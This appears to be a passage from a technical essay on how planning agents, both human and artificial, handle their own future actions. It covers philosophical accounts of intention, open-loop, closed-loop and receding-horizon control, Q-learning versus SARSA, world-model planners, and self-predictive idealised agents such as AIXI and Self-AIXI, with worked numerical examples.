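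Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is needed so often. In their example, someone writing an important memo takes a break to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing will keep her from finishing the memo, but enough of them together will. To be rational, she must stop early enough to finish. It doesn't matter whether she stops at a moment she fixed in advance, so there may be no plan for her later self to follow.

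Even an agent that never wavers can fail to act. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* describes a person who can get up, believes he should, and intends at every instant to get up now, but stays in bed.

He has kept his intention but failed to carry it out. The probability q that the agent keeps working on the commission is therefore the probability that it keeps its plan multiplied by the probability that it acts on a plan it has kept. If the agent never gives up its plan but acts on it only 30% of the time, q is 0.3, and making its intentions more stable would not raise it. Accepting is then worth −0.5, even if the work is certain to succeed when the agent keeps at it.

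### Whether intending includes predicting

Philosophers disagree about what someone who intends to do something must believe about whether she will do it. In Bratman's standard case, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will, because he tends to ride home on autopilot once he is on his bike.

Gilbert Harman held that people who intend to do something think that they will do it. A review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with a joke about a man whose retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. Velleman went further and described intentions as expectations that people want to fulfil and that lead them to do so. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler go further still and claim that an intention simply is a belief about what one will do, held because the act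 seems worth doing and not because the evidence points to it. They argue that this explains why people plan around their intentions. For example, a woman who intends to be in Paris in February arranges to meet her friends there, which would be puzzling if she thought it an open question whether she would go.

The cyclist seems to be a counterexample, since he has the intention without the belief. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that intentions can be partial, just as beliefs can. Someone may intend to go to a party without having quite made up her mind, or intend to fly to Paris only if no volcano grounds the plane. But the cyclist may have made up his mind completely. He doubts his memory, and it is hard to see why that should weaken his intention. Another reply is that he intends only to try to stop, but if he is likely to forget, he can't be sure he will even try.

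Bratman requires only that a person's plans be consistent with her beliefs. She may not intend to do what she believes she won't do, but she need not believe that she will do it. The cyclist meets this condition if he merely doubts that he will stop. This fits the case better, but it makes the intention less useful as a fixed point for further planning. He can sensibly work out which route passes the shop, but when plans depend on whether he stops, he also needs a forecast. He should not promise a friend the book for that evening unless he has some idea how likely he is to remember.

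Elizabeth Anscombe starts from what people are doing now. She held that someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself or infer it from evidence. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, recounts her example of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Likewise, if the cyclist rides past the shop, his mistake is in what he did, not in what he thought.

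Donald Davidson objected that a man can be intentionally making ten carbon copies as he writes without knowing whether he is succeeding. Anscombe's defenders say that he does know he is making ten copies, even if some fail to come through. This reply helps less with work planned for next month, because an agent at stage 1 needs to know whether it will finish, and being on the way to finishing does not guarantee that it will. Similarly, a cyclist whose route passes a shop does not know that he will stop there, however firmly he intends to.

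Paul Grice complained that forming beliefs about one's actions without enough prior evidence would be "licensed wishful thinking". He thought people infer what they will do from what they have decided and what they know of their abilities. One answer to Grice is that forming the intention provides the evidence, because a person who knows that she intends to act, and that her intentions are effective, has good grounds for expecting to act. But both this answer and Grice's view make the forecast depend on how effective her intentions are. *Why Cognitivism* reviews the usual arguments that intending entails believing, including the argument from planning, and finds none compelling.

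Grice's account seems the most useful for an agent deciding whether to accept the commission. The agent's intention to finish is evidence that it will, and may be better evidence than its general record if it has rarely made a definite plan before. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the agent has carried out similar intentions. On this account, the agent still needs to predict its own actions, but planning gives it new grounds for the prediction.

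### Resolving against the record

This advice is hard to follow for someone with a poor record. Like Vavova's marathon runner, she can hardly make a sincere resolution while expecting to break it. Marušić (2012) raises the same problem in *Belief and Difficult Action* for a smoker who decides to quit. In a later book, *Evidence and Agency*, he argues that the smoker can rationally believe she will succeed if quitting is important to her.

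In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler explain how evidence should figure in such a decision. They again use the marathon example, with a runner who has an 80% chance of going through with the race if she gets a place. She can decide to run on condition that she wins a place in the lottery, but not on condition that she runs. Similarly, she can plan to run unless she injures her ankle, but not unless she feels like staying in bed. An injury would be a reason not to run, while merely wanting to skip the race would not.

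She should take the difficulty of the race into account by asking whether it is worth the effort, training for it, and perhaps watching films about runners in the last week to keep up her resolve. But she should not treat the 80% as a prediction about herself. Marušić and Schwenkler concede that the 20% chance of failure may keep her from knowing that she will run, though she may still believe it. Similarly, someone who often makes arithmetical mistakes may not know the answer to a long sum even when she has worked it out correctly.

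Marušić and Schwenkler's account is less convincing about how an agent should choose its means. Suppose an agent that finishes one commission in five can pay 2 for a supervisor. If the supervisor would raise its chance of finishing to 0.6, accepting a commission and hiring the supervisor is worth 15 × 0.6 − 5 − 2 = 2. If the supervisor would raise it only to 0.4, the same plan is worth −1, and the agent should decline the commission. An agent that believed outright that it would finish would see no point in paying a supervisor. Marušić and Schwenkler would tell it to respect the difficulty of the work, but it can't tell whether the supervisor is worth the money without estimating how likely it is to finish.

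### Where the four views part

Levi and the sophisticated chooser regard finishing the commission as a later choice, which the agent at stage 1 can only forecast. A resolute chooser regards it as part of what it chooses at stage 1. Bratman's planner treats it as settled unless something reopens the question. The dispute over whether an agent may have a credence that it will accept does not resolve this disagreement, since people on either side can allow forecasts of finishing. The disagreement is partly about values and reasons and partly about how much adopting a plan affects what an agent later does. An agent that always carried out its plans could forecast its later actions from the plan, while an agent whose plans made no difference could rely only on its record and its circumstances.

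It is also unclear how explicit an agent's forecast must be. Bratman's planner keeps its mornings free and refuses other work as though it expects to finish, but it may store no probability of finishing. Acting this way is enough while its circumstances stay the same and its habits suit them. An agent that has to decide whether to pay for a supervisor, or whether a smaller penalty makes the work worth accepting, needs something closer to an explicit estimate.

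The views also differ in how accurate they require the agent to be. A sophisticated chooser needs to be right about whether its p is above or below 1/3. If its true p is 0.9, it can underestimate itself badly and still choose correctly. If its true p is 0.3, a slight overestimate leads it to accept, but it loses only 0.5 on average. Bratman asks only that the agent not believe it will fail, and Marušić lets it believe it will succeed even when success is unlikely. An agent with a p of 0.2 that accepts because of such a belief loses 2 on average, unless the belief itself makes it more likely to finish. Forming an intention may make finishing more likely, but psychologists have found that it can also make people overconfident about what they will do.

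## What planning algorithms assume about their own later actions

A planning program cannot compare present actions without some assumption about what will follow them. Its programmer therefore has to decide whether the program chooses its later actions, forecasts them or relies on them, whereas a person can plan without deciding this. The assumption appears in the formula that the program maximises, where anyone can check it.

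### Three ways to plan

Suppose an agent will act N times. At step k it is in a state x_k, takes an action u_k and receives a reward r that depends on both. Chance may help determine the next state. The agent wants to maximise

E[ r(x_0, u_0) + r(x_1, u_1) + … + r(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do.

An open-loop planner searches over lists of actions u_0, …, u_{N−1} and picks the list with the highest expected total reward. It chooses its later actions along with its first, but each is a single fixed action that doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime.

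A closed-loop planner searches over rules. For each step it looks for a function π_k that gives an action for every state the agent might be in, or for everything it might have observed if it cannot see the whole state. It can find the best rules by dynamic programming, a form of backward induction. If V_k(x) is the most the agent can expect from step k onward when it is in state x, then

V_k(x) = max over u of E[ r(x, u) + V_{k+1}(x′) ],

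where x′ is the next state and V_N is 0.

Receding-horizon replanning, which engineers call model predictive control, solves an open-loop problem at every step. The agent finds the best list of actions for the next H steps from its current state, carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again. Its behaviour therefore responds to what it observes, even though each plan is a fixed list. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes the method as a way of building a feedback controller from repeated open-loop solutions.

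| | The planner searches over | How it treats later actions | What the agent later does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop plan | Lists of actions | Maximises over them, one action per step | Follows the list |
| Closed-loop policy | Rules | Maximises over them, one action per situation | Follows the rule |
| Receding-horizon replanning | Lists, afresh at every step | Maximises over them, one action per step | Takes the first action of each new list |

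None of these methods forecasts later actions the way a sophisticated chooser does, but a method called rollout comes closer. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) explain that the agent starts with a simple policy, works out what would happen if it took each available action now and followed that policy afterward, and takes the action with the best result. It treats its later actions as given, but it will not act as it assumed, because at the next step it will do another rollout instead of following the simple policy. This mistake is fairly safe, because the notes prove that an agent using rollout does at least as well as one that follows the simple policy throughout.

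### Two doors

A prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The agent can open a door immediately or first pay 1 to see where the prize is.

The best closed-loop policy is to look and then open the door with the prize, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An open-loop planner has only these plans to choose from:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Left | 5 |
| Right | 5 |
| Look, then left | 4 |
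| Look, then right | 4 |

Each plan has to name a door in advance, so looking costs 1 and changes nothing. The agent guesses and expects 5.

Replanning does not solve the problem, because the agent has to decide whether to look before it can make a new plan. If it looked and then replanned, it would value the door with the prize at 10 and open it. But it decides whether to look by comparing the same four values, so it opens a door at the first step and never looks.

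The replanner makes a wrong assumption about its own later behaviour. The plan "look, then left" has it opening the left door even when it has just seen the prize behind the right one, which it would never do. An accurate self-model would correct this by predicting that the agent will open whichever door has the prize. A closed-loop planner needs no separate self-model, because "open the door with the prize" is one of the rules it searches over.

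This works only if the agent will follow its policy. Suppose that after looking, it opens the wrong door with probability e. Looking is then worth 10(1 − e) − 1, which is less than the 5 expected from guessing if e is above 0.4. In that case the agent should guess, but a closed-loop planner that leaves e out of its model will still select looking.

Planners can make the same mistake when the agent gets information without having to seek it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent moves twice, up or down each time. If it starts with down, it gets 20. If it starts with up, it lands in one of two equally likely states, and the next move that earns 30 in one earns 0 in the other. Every fixed plan that starts with up therefore averages 15, so an open-loop planner starts with down and gets 20. A closed-loop planner goes up, observes its state and chooses the move that earns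 30. A replanner also starts with down, since it compares the same fixed plans.

One possible repair is to give the agent a bonus for gathering information. With a bonus of 2, the agent in the two-door problem would pay 1 to look but refuse to pay 3, although paying 3 would leave it with 7 on average. With a bonus of 8, it would pay 7 to look and end up with 3. The correct bonus is 5, the difference between the 10 it can get once it knows where the prize is and the 5 it can expect from guessing. Calculating that bonus requires knowing what the agent would do with the information.

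Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested four planners with bonuses for information in a small simulated maze. A cue revealed which of two places was the goal but then sent the agent to a random position, so its best next move depended on where it landed as well as on what it had learned. One planner replanned at every step, but its plans could not make later actions depend on later states. It visited the cue in all 100 episodes but achieved the best outcome in only one. Another planner, which compared fixed sequences of actions, achieved it in 12. The two planners whose plans let later actions depend on later states achieved it in 98 and 95.

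Another planner let later actions depend on the state but had no bonus. It never visited the cue and achieved the best outcome in 44 episodes. It probably skipped the cue because its later actions could depend directly on where the goal was, even if the agent had not found out. The equivalent mistake in the two-door problem would be to value "wait, then open the door with the prize" at 10. A policy has to be limited to what the agent will know at each step. The result does not show that closed-loop planning needs a bonus, since none is needed in the two-door problem.

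### When fixed plans lose little

Open-loop planning does as well as following a policy if the agent knows its starting state and each action has only one possible outcome. The agent can then predict which state a policy would lead it to at each step, so it can list in advance the actions it would take. For example, if it knows that the prize is on the left, "left" is worth 10 and it has no reason to look first.

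The agent's own reliability is part of this condition. If it abandons four out of five commissions for no reason it can foresee, its future is uncertain even when the client and the work are completely predictable.

Looking can also take away more reward than the information adds. If looking reduced the reward by 6, it would be worth 4, and the agent should guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* (Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein, 1996) presents an algorithm that learns when an observation is worth the lost reward and when to act for a while without one.

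According to *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), if the noise is small, with size ε, a good open-loop plan has an expected cost within about ε² of the best possible, so halving the noise cuts the gap to roughly a quarter. This result does not help with the two doors, where the uncertainty is large and the different possibilities require completely different actions.

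Replanning does at least as well on average as the best fixed plan if each new plan properly accounts for chance. A popular shortcut is to plan as if every uncertain quantity will take its average value. According to the 2009 lecture notes, this shortcut is optimal for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but in other cases it can do worse than a fixed plan.

Ignoring future observations hurts replanning more when the agent would not otherwise learn what it needs. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) simulates a controller that has two steps to keep a drifting system near zero, with uncertainty about how strongly its input affects the system. In one of the paper's seven cases, even the direction of the effect was unknown, and the initial estimate of the effect was zero. Four methods, including replanning with open-loop plans, chose a first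 input of 0, which revealed nothing about the effect, and their average cost was 24.10. The best first input was 1.67, which reduced the cost to 17.60 because it revealed how the system responded. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method, which anticipates future measurements, chose 2.40 and had a cost of 18.70.

In the other six cases, the task called for a large input anyway, and the controller learned from the result without planning to. Open-loop replanning came within 5% of the lowest cost and beat Bar-Shalom and Tse's method each time. A rough attempt to anticipate future information can therefore give worse results than ignoring it.

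Engineers also use replanning because finding the best policy is often impractical. The lecture notes give the example of a network of ten queues that can each hold up to 20 jobs, which has about 10 trillion states. A policy needs an action for each state, while a replanner only needs a good list of actions for its current state. *SACBP* (2020) cites quadrotors and fast off-road driving among the applications where replanning has worked well in real time.

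### How engineers keep plans and actions together

The simplest way to allow for later corrections is to build them into the plan. *Path Planning Games* (2019) uses the rule

u_t = ū_t + K(x_t − x̄_t),

where ū_t is the planned action, x̄_t the predicted state and K a fixed number that sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot should be at the 10-metre mark and moving at 2 metres per second, but it has only reached 9 metres. With K = −0.5, it speeds up to 2.5. With K = 0, the rule becomes an open-loop plan. Corrections like this keep a robot close to its route, but they won't find it another route if a door turns out to be shut.

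Given how the agent will correct itself, the planner can calculate how far the agent might stray from the planned path. Engineers call the region around the path where the agent might end up a tube. If disturbances can push a robot at most 0.3 metres off course before its corrections bring it back, the planner keeps the path at least 0.3 metres from every wall. The tube predicts the agent's own behaviour, but only as a range. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) uses the tube for safe exploration. One calculation fixes the tube, then a second picks the actions within it that will reveal most about the system.

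A replanner with a short horizon must also assume something about what happens after its plan ends. Findeisen, Imsland and colleagues discuss methods that add a penalty for the plan's final state and often require that state to lie in a particular region. Within that region, a simple known controller could take over and keep the system under control, with further penalties adding up to no more than the one for the final state.

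This is enough to prove that a replanner makes steady progress if its model is accurate. Suppose a plan has a predicted total cost of 10, and its first step has a cost of 3. At the next step, the agent could follow the rest of the old plan and then use the simple controller, for a total of at most 7. It picks a new plan only if that plan is at least as good, so the predicted total falls to 7 or less. The same argument applies at every later step. The agent doesn't have to predict its later plans or stick to the old one, because any new plan it picks must be at least as good as continuing with the old one.

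Stricter commitments are useful when several controllers have to coordinate. Vehicles in a convoy, for example, may each send their planned path to the vehicle behind, which uses it as a forecast. If the vehicle in front could replan freely, the forecast might be badly wrong, so designers can limit how far each vehicle may depart from its announced path. If a vehicle announces that it will be at the 50-metre mark at a certain time and the limit is 2 metres, the vehicle behind only has to keep clear of the stretch from 48 to 52 metres at that time. A tighter limit makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the vehicle in front less able to react to something unexpected. As in Bratman's account of human planning, others can rely on the announced plan because it restricts later choices.

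### The best later action or the likely one

An agent that learns from experience may not search over plans at all, but its value estimates still rest on some assumption about its later actions. In Q-learning, as in the commission example, that is the best next action. In SARSA, a closely related algorithm, it is the action the agent really takes. The two update their estimates toward these targets:

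```
Q-learning:   R + γ × (highest value of any action in the next state)
SARSA:        R + γ × (value of the action the agent takes in the next state)
```

R is the reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. SARSA is named for the state, action, reward, state and action that its update uses.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two in their reinforcement learning textbook, using a task called cliff walking. An agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten it picks at random to explore.

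Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA finds a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During learning, SARSA gets more reward, roughly −25 per attempt against about −50 for Q-learning, because the Q-learning agent keeps stepping off the edge by accident.

The risk comes from exploration. With four possible moves, an agent at the edge has a 0.1/4 = 0.025 chance of randomly stepping off. This adds an expected penalty of 2.5 to each step there, not counting the walk back from the start. The standard grid has ten squares along the edge, so the short route's extra expected penalty is about 25. Going along the top row takes only four more steps.

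To see how the two updates differ, suppose that the agent is on an edge square where moving right is worth −5, moving up or left is worth −7, and stepping off is worth −113. Q-learning uses the best value, −5. *Temporal Difference Learning*, a set of online course notes, points out that SARSA in effect uses an average over what the agent might do, which here is

0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −7.8.

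The SARSA agent therefore learns that edge squares are worse for an agent that sometimes moves at random. Its prediction that it will slip is only implicit in the values it learns, as with the running average of payoffs from accepting commissions.

The same difference appears in the two-door problem. Assume the agent's state includes what it has seen. If it picks a door at random one time in ten, it opens the wrong door 5% of the time after looking. Q-learning gives looking a value of 9, as a closed-loop planner does, while SARSA gives it a value of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5.

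The more useful estimate depends on how the agent will behave later. If its designers will switch off exploration after training, Q-learning has already found the right route, and its assumption about later actions comes true. If the slips will continue, SARSA's values are more accurate. When exploration fades gradually, both methods end up with the shortest route. If it stops suddenly, a SARSA agent may stay on the long route, because it no longer visits the edge and can't discover that the edge has become safe.

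### Replanning with learned world models

Many recent robot controllers plan with a world model learned from data, and some of their failures come from replanning. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulation. It planned five blocks of movements at a time, and its training rewarded plans that ended at the goal. When it carried out all five before replanning, it succeeded in 88% of 50 trials. When it replanned after every block of movements, which should have helped, it succeeded in only 52%.

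Each new plan had a new deadline, always five blocks away. The controller kept approaching the goal and putting off its arrival, which Bansal and colleagues call "horizon-reset procrastination". Allowing 200 movements instead of 50 made no difference. They found that the remaining distance D, measured in the model's internal units, changed from one plan to the next roughly as

D_new = 0.579 × D_old + 0.041.

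Repeating this makes D level off at 0.041/(1 − 0.579), or about 0.097. The low success rate suggests that this was often too far from the goal to count as reaching it.

The controller resembles Strotz's spendthrift because its aim shifts slightly with each new plan. It first plans to be at the goal after block 5, then after block 6, and so on, each time naively assuming that it will carry out the plan to the end. Bansal and colleagues fixed this by giving the controller a different aim rather than teaching it to predict its later plans. They trained it to reach each goal as quickly as the recorded examples had. The success rate rose to 94% with constant replanning and stayed at 88% with full plans.

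Executing a plan for longer is also risky because the model's errors build up. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the possible loss from reusing an old plan can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step doubles an error, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes 32 millimetres after five steps. The method keeps the current plan until the difference between the predicted and observed states exceeds a threshold. This threshold shrinks when predictions have been poor or when small movements have large effects, as they do near the hinge of a door.

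On a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 for replanning at every step, and it used over 80% fewer model calculations. The method works much like Bratman's habits of reconsideration.

Putting more effort into each plan does not necessarily help either. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied how long a planner worked on one decision in the same block-pushing task, keeping everything before that decision the same. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement, it succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one case, 4 rounds produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the agent succeeded. With 8 or 12 rounds, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, but the agent failed. All the changes occurred in a single scene, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is. Chen also could not tell whether the model was wrong or the agent's later decisions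 spoiled a good start. The predicted cost depends both on the model and on the assumption that the agent will carry out the whole plan.

Other planners look only a few steps ahead and rely on a learned value estimate for everything after that. In a family of methods called TD-MPC, the estimate assumes that a learned policy will take over at the end of the plan, although the planner will still be choosing the actions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that these estimates can greatly overstate how well even the learned policy would do. The error was 15% for a simple hopping robot and 2,159% for a simulated humanoid learning to run. Because the planner always chooses the actions, the agent seldom visits the situations that the learned policy would lead to and rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimates.

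Their remedy is to keep the learned policy close to what the planner actually does. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) reports that this raised the average score on a humanoid running task from 196 to 852 but made no real difference on a hard balancing task, where both methods scored about 100. Boyalakuntla and colleagues raised the balancing score to 387, with large differences between runs, through changes that included giving a value estimate less weight in planning when several learned versions of it disagreed. The same changes lowered the average running score to 658. Training the policy to match the planner also makes it more like a self-model, since it then predicts what the agent will do when it plans again.

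## Agents that choose by predicting their own behaviour

If a learned policy can predict what a planner will do, the planner could rely on those predictions instead of searching over its later actions. Theorists have studied how well this would work using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. These agents don't need to predict their later actions to save time, so any need to predict them must have another reason.

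### AIXI and Self-AIXI

The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its environment is unknown, so AIXI gives some weight to every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight for simpler ones, and adjusts the weights by Bayes's rule as it makes observations. It then searches over all its possible future actions and observations and takes the first action of the best policy. No real computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a standard for judging other agents.

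AIXI plans without a self-model because it assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. Wyeth (2025) remarks in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that AIXI's deliberation about its actions takes the place of predicting them.

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a related agent, Self-AIXI, that chooses only its present action and forecasts the rest. Alongside its weights for environments, it has weights for the policies it might be following. Its self-model, ζ, is the weighted average of what those policies would do. The two agents' rules are:

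```
AIXI:       take the action a with the highest Q(h, a), where
            Q(h, a) = average over e of
                      [ r + γ × (highest Q of any next action) ]

Self-AIXI:  take the action a with the highest Q(h, a), where
            Q(h, a) = average over e of
                      [ r + γ × (average Q of the next actions, weighted by ζ) ]
```

Here h is the history so far, e is what the agent observes next, r is the reward that comes with it, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Both agents average over e using their weights for environments. The rules differ only in the last line, where AIXI assumes it will take the best next action and Self-AIXI averages over the actions it might take, as SARSA in effect does.

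### Where the forecast enters

Suppose that Self-AIXI is offered the commission and thinks it might be following either of two policies. Rewards are not discounted.

| Policy | Weight | Chance of accepting | Chance of finishing once it has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Flighty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Its self-model gives accepting a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Accepting would be evidence that it is steady, and would raise the weight of that policy to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The probability of finishing after accepting is then

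p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so accepting is worth 15 × 0.5 − 5 = 2.5. Declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts. AIXI would also accept, but it would value accepting at 10.

The agent accepts even though it gave itself only a 0.32 chance of doing so. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives a formula for the value of an action in which the environment's probabilities enter from the present step on and the self-model's enter only from the next step. The 0.32 therefore doesn't affect the value of accepting, which fits Spohn's view that an agent's probability for its present choice shouldn't count. The forecast p does affect that value, but it is about a later choice, and Levi allowed agents to predict their later choices.

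Self-AIXI still violates the strong thesis because it assigns a probability to its present action. It also uses that probability, dividing by 0.32 to work out what accepting would reveal about its policy. An agent of Levi's kind could avoid using such a probability by starting with a credence of 0.5 in finishing, conditional on accepting.

An agent might also not treat its present action as evidence about which policy it is following. In the example, p would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, accepting would be worth −1.1, and the agent would decline. One equation in the 2023 paper omits the update on the present action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* says this is probably a mistake and notes that it would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of causal one.

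### Whether Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI

Once Self-AIXI has accepted, finishing is a present option worth 10 and abandoning is worth −5, so it is certain to finish. Its forecast of 0.5 was too low. Unlike an agent that has finished only one commission in five, Self-AIXI always acts on its own valuations, but it had not yet learned this when it made the forecast.

The agent can learn from experience. Finishing the first commission raises the weight of the steady policy from 0.5 to 0.9, so accepting the next one is worth about 8.2. But p can never rise above 0.9, because neither policy in the table always finishes. To predict itself perfectly, the agent would need its actual policy to be among those it considers.

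Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on the list. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the whole list. Adding a policy changes the agent's forecasts, which may change what it does, so that the added policy no longer describes its behaviour. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a list that meets the condition.

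*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* supplied one in 2025, using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The device answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same device. A program could normally make any such predictor wrong by looking up its own predicted output and then producing a different one. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar solution.

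The second condition is more controversial. The proof has three steps:

1. The self-model learns to predict what the agent does.
2. The agent already takes the best action given that forecast, so it could gain almost nothing by changing a single action.
3. If no single change would help at any point, the whole policy is close to the best.

The agent learns about itself only in situations it reaches, but the last step also depends on how it would behave in situations it avoids. Catt and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent would not fall much further short of the best policy after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They called such a policy "sensible off-policy" and conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies this except in exotic cases.

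Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion", and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody has shown that the condition holds for any choice of policies and environments. Wyeth gives a fairly ordinary counterexample, in which an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it stays on the first island and never finds out that it would have swum.

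### How a forecast can keep an agent from testing it

The same thing can happen with the commission. Suppose the steady policy starts with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2. Accepting would raise this weight to about 0.17, which makes p about 0.24 and the value of accepting about −1.4, so the agent declines. Because the flighty policy declines more often, declining is evidence that the agent is flighty, and the steady policy's weight falls to about 0.013. This makes accepting the next offer look even worse, so the agent never accepts a commission, even though it would finish any it accepted.

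Searching further ahead helps only to a limited extent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers agents that search over their first k actions and use their self-model to predict the rest. The hope is that as the self-model learns to predict this search, a k-step search will become equivalent to a 2k-step search, and then to even longer ones. The paper proves that such agents approach full planning, but again only under additional assumptions.

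A longer job shows why a fixed k is not enough. Suppose that after accepting, the agent must choose to continue three times, and that its self-model gives each continuation a probability of 0.5. With k = 2, the agent searches over accepting and the first continuation and forecasts the other two, so it sets p to 0.25, values accepting at −1.25, and declines. With k = 3, it forecasts only one continuation, so accepting is worth 2.5, but one more stage would make it decline too. An agent with any fixed k will decline a long enough job, even though it would in fact have carried on to the end.

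Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, fixed the proof by having Self-AIXI act at random some of the time. If the agent picks at random on one step in ten, it accepts at least 5% of the commissions it is offered, usually finishes them, and so learns to predict that it will finish those it accepts. Kim and Lee proved that the agent's prospects end up within a small margin of the best possible. Their proof doesn't assume that the agent is sensible off-policy, but it still requires the agent's own policy to be on its list.

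The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. If it does so at one step in ten, it will abandon 5% of the commissions it accepts, so accepting is worth 9.25 instead of 10. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. The agent on the island would eventually jump in by chance, and might then sink by chance. Once it had drowned, it would count as optimal because it could do no better. Catt and colleagues had set aside such standards as too strong, noting that agents that meet them are certain to die.

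An agent that always assumes it will act well avoids this trap, but it cannot learn that it acts badly. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, just as a naive chooser keeps accepting commissions. An agent with a self-model could learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and stay out of them.

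Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here and has suggested that an agent could start with strong but revisable trust in itself. Wyeth published a proof that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it trusted itself enough, but later marked the proof as broken. Full planning also doesn't protect an agent from false beliefs about its environment. If an agent is convinced that any change in its behaviour will lead to disaster, it never makes the change that would show the belief is false.

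### Agents among similar agents

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that this is a mistake when the environment contains other agents, for two reasons. The other agents may be trying to predict the agent, so it can't predict them without considering what they expect it to do. They may also resemble it, as copies of the same AI model do, in which case its own behaviour is evidence about theirs.

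The paper therefore describes embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent learns about its environment from its own actions as well as its observations. Suppose it gives a particular policy a prior probability of 1/100, both for itself and for another agent. If it treats the two as unrelated, the probability it gives to both following this policy is 1/10,000. If it is at least half sure that they are copies, that probability is at least 1/200. A Bayesian predictor's total expected error, on a standard logarithmic measure, is at most the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. If both agents do follow the policy, this limit is 9.2 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. These are upper limits, and the paper notes that the actual errors can be equal.

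Applying AIXI's method of prediction to actions and observations together is not enough to build such an agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent built this way in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses, so it may never learn to predict what happens. Reflective oracles solve this problem too.

The main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself:

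| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An embedded agent that knows it is facing a copy expects the copy to choose as it does. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

The paper also considers an agent that is unsure whether it is facing a copy. Let s be its credence that the other player is a copy, and q its credence that it will itself cooperate. If the other player is not a copy, it cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. Then

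value of cooperating = 2(s + (1 − s)q)
value of defecting = 1 + 2(1 − s)q.

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it is more than half sure that it is facing a copy.

If two copies play repeatedly and care only about the current round, they can learn that they are copies. Suppose s, the probability each assigns to facing a copy, starts at 0.25, and an unrelated player would defect in the first round with probability 1/2 and in both of the first two rounds with probability 1/4. Both copies defect in the first round. Because matching moves are more likely between copies, s rises to 0.4. After they defect again, s rises to 0.57, and they cooperate from then on. If s starts too low, they may defect forever.

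A causal decision theorist would defect even against a known copy of itself. If x is the agent's credence that the twin will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever x is, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is always worth $1,000 more. The causal theorist can agree that two cooperators do better than two defectors, but neither twin can make the other cooperate, so neither has a reason to give up the extra 1.

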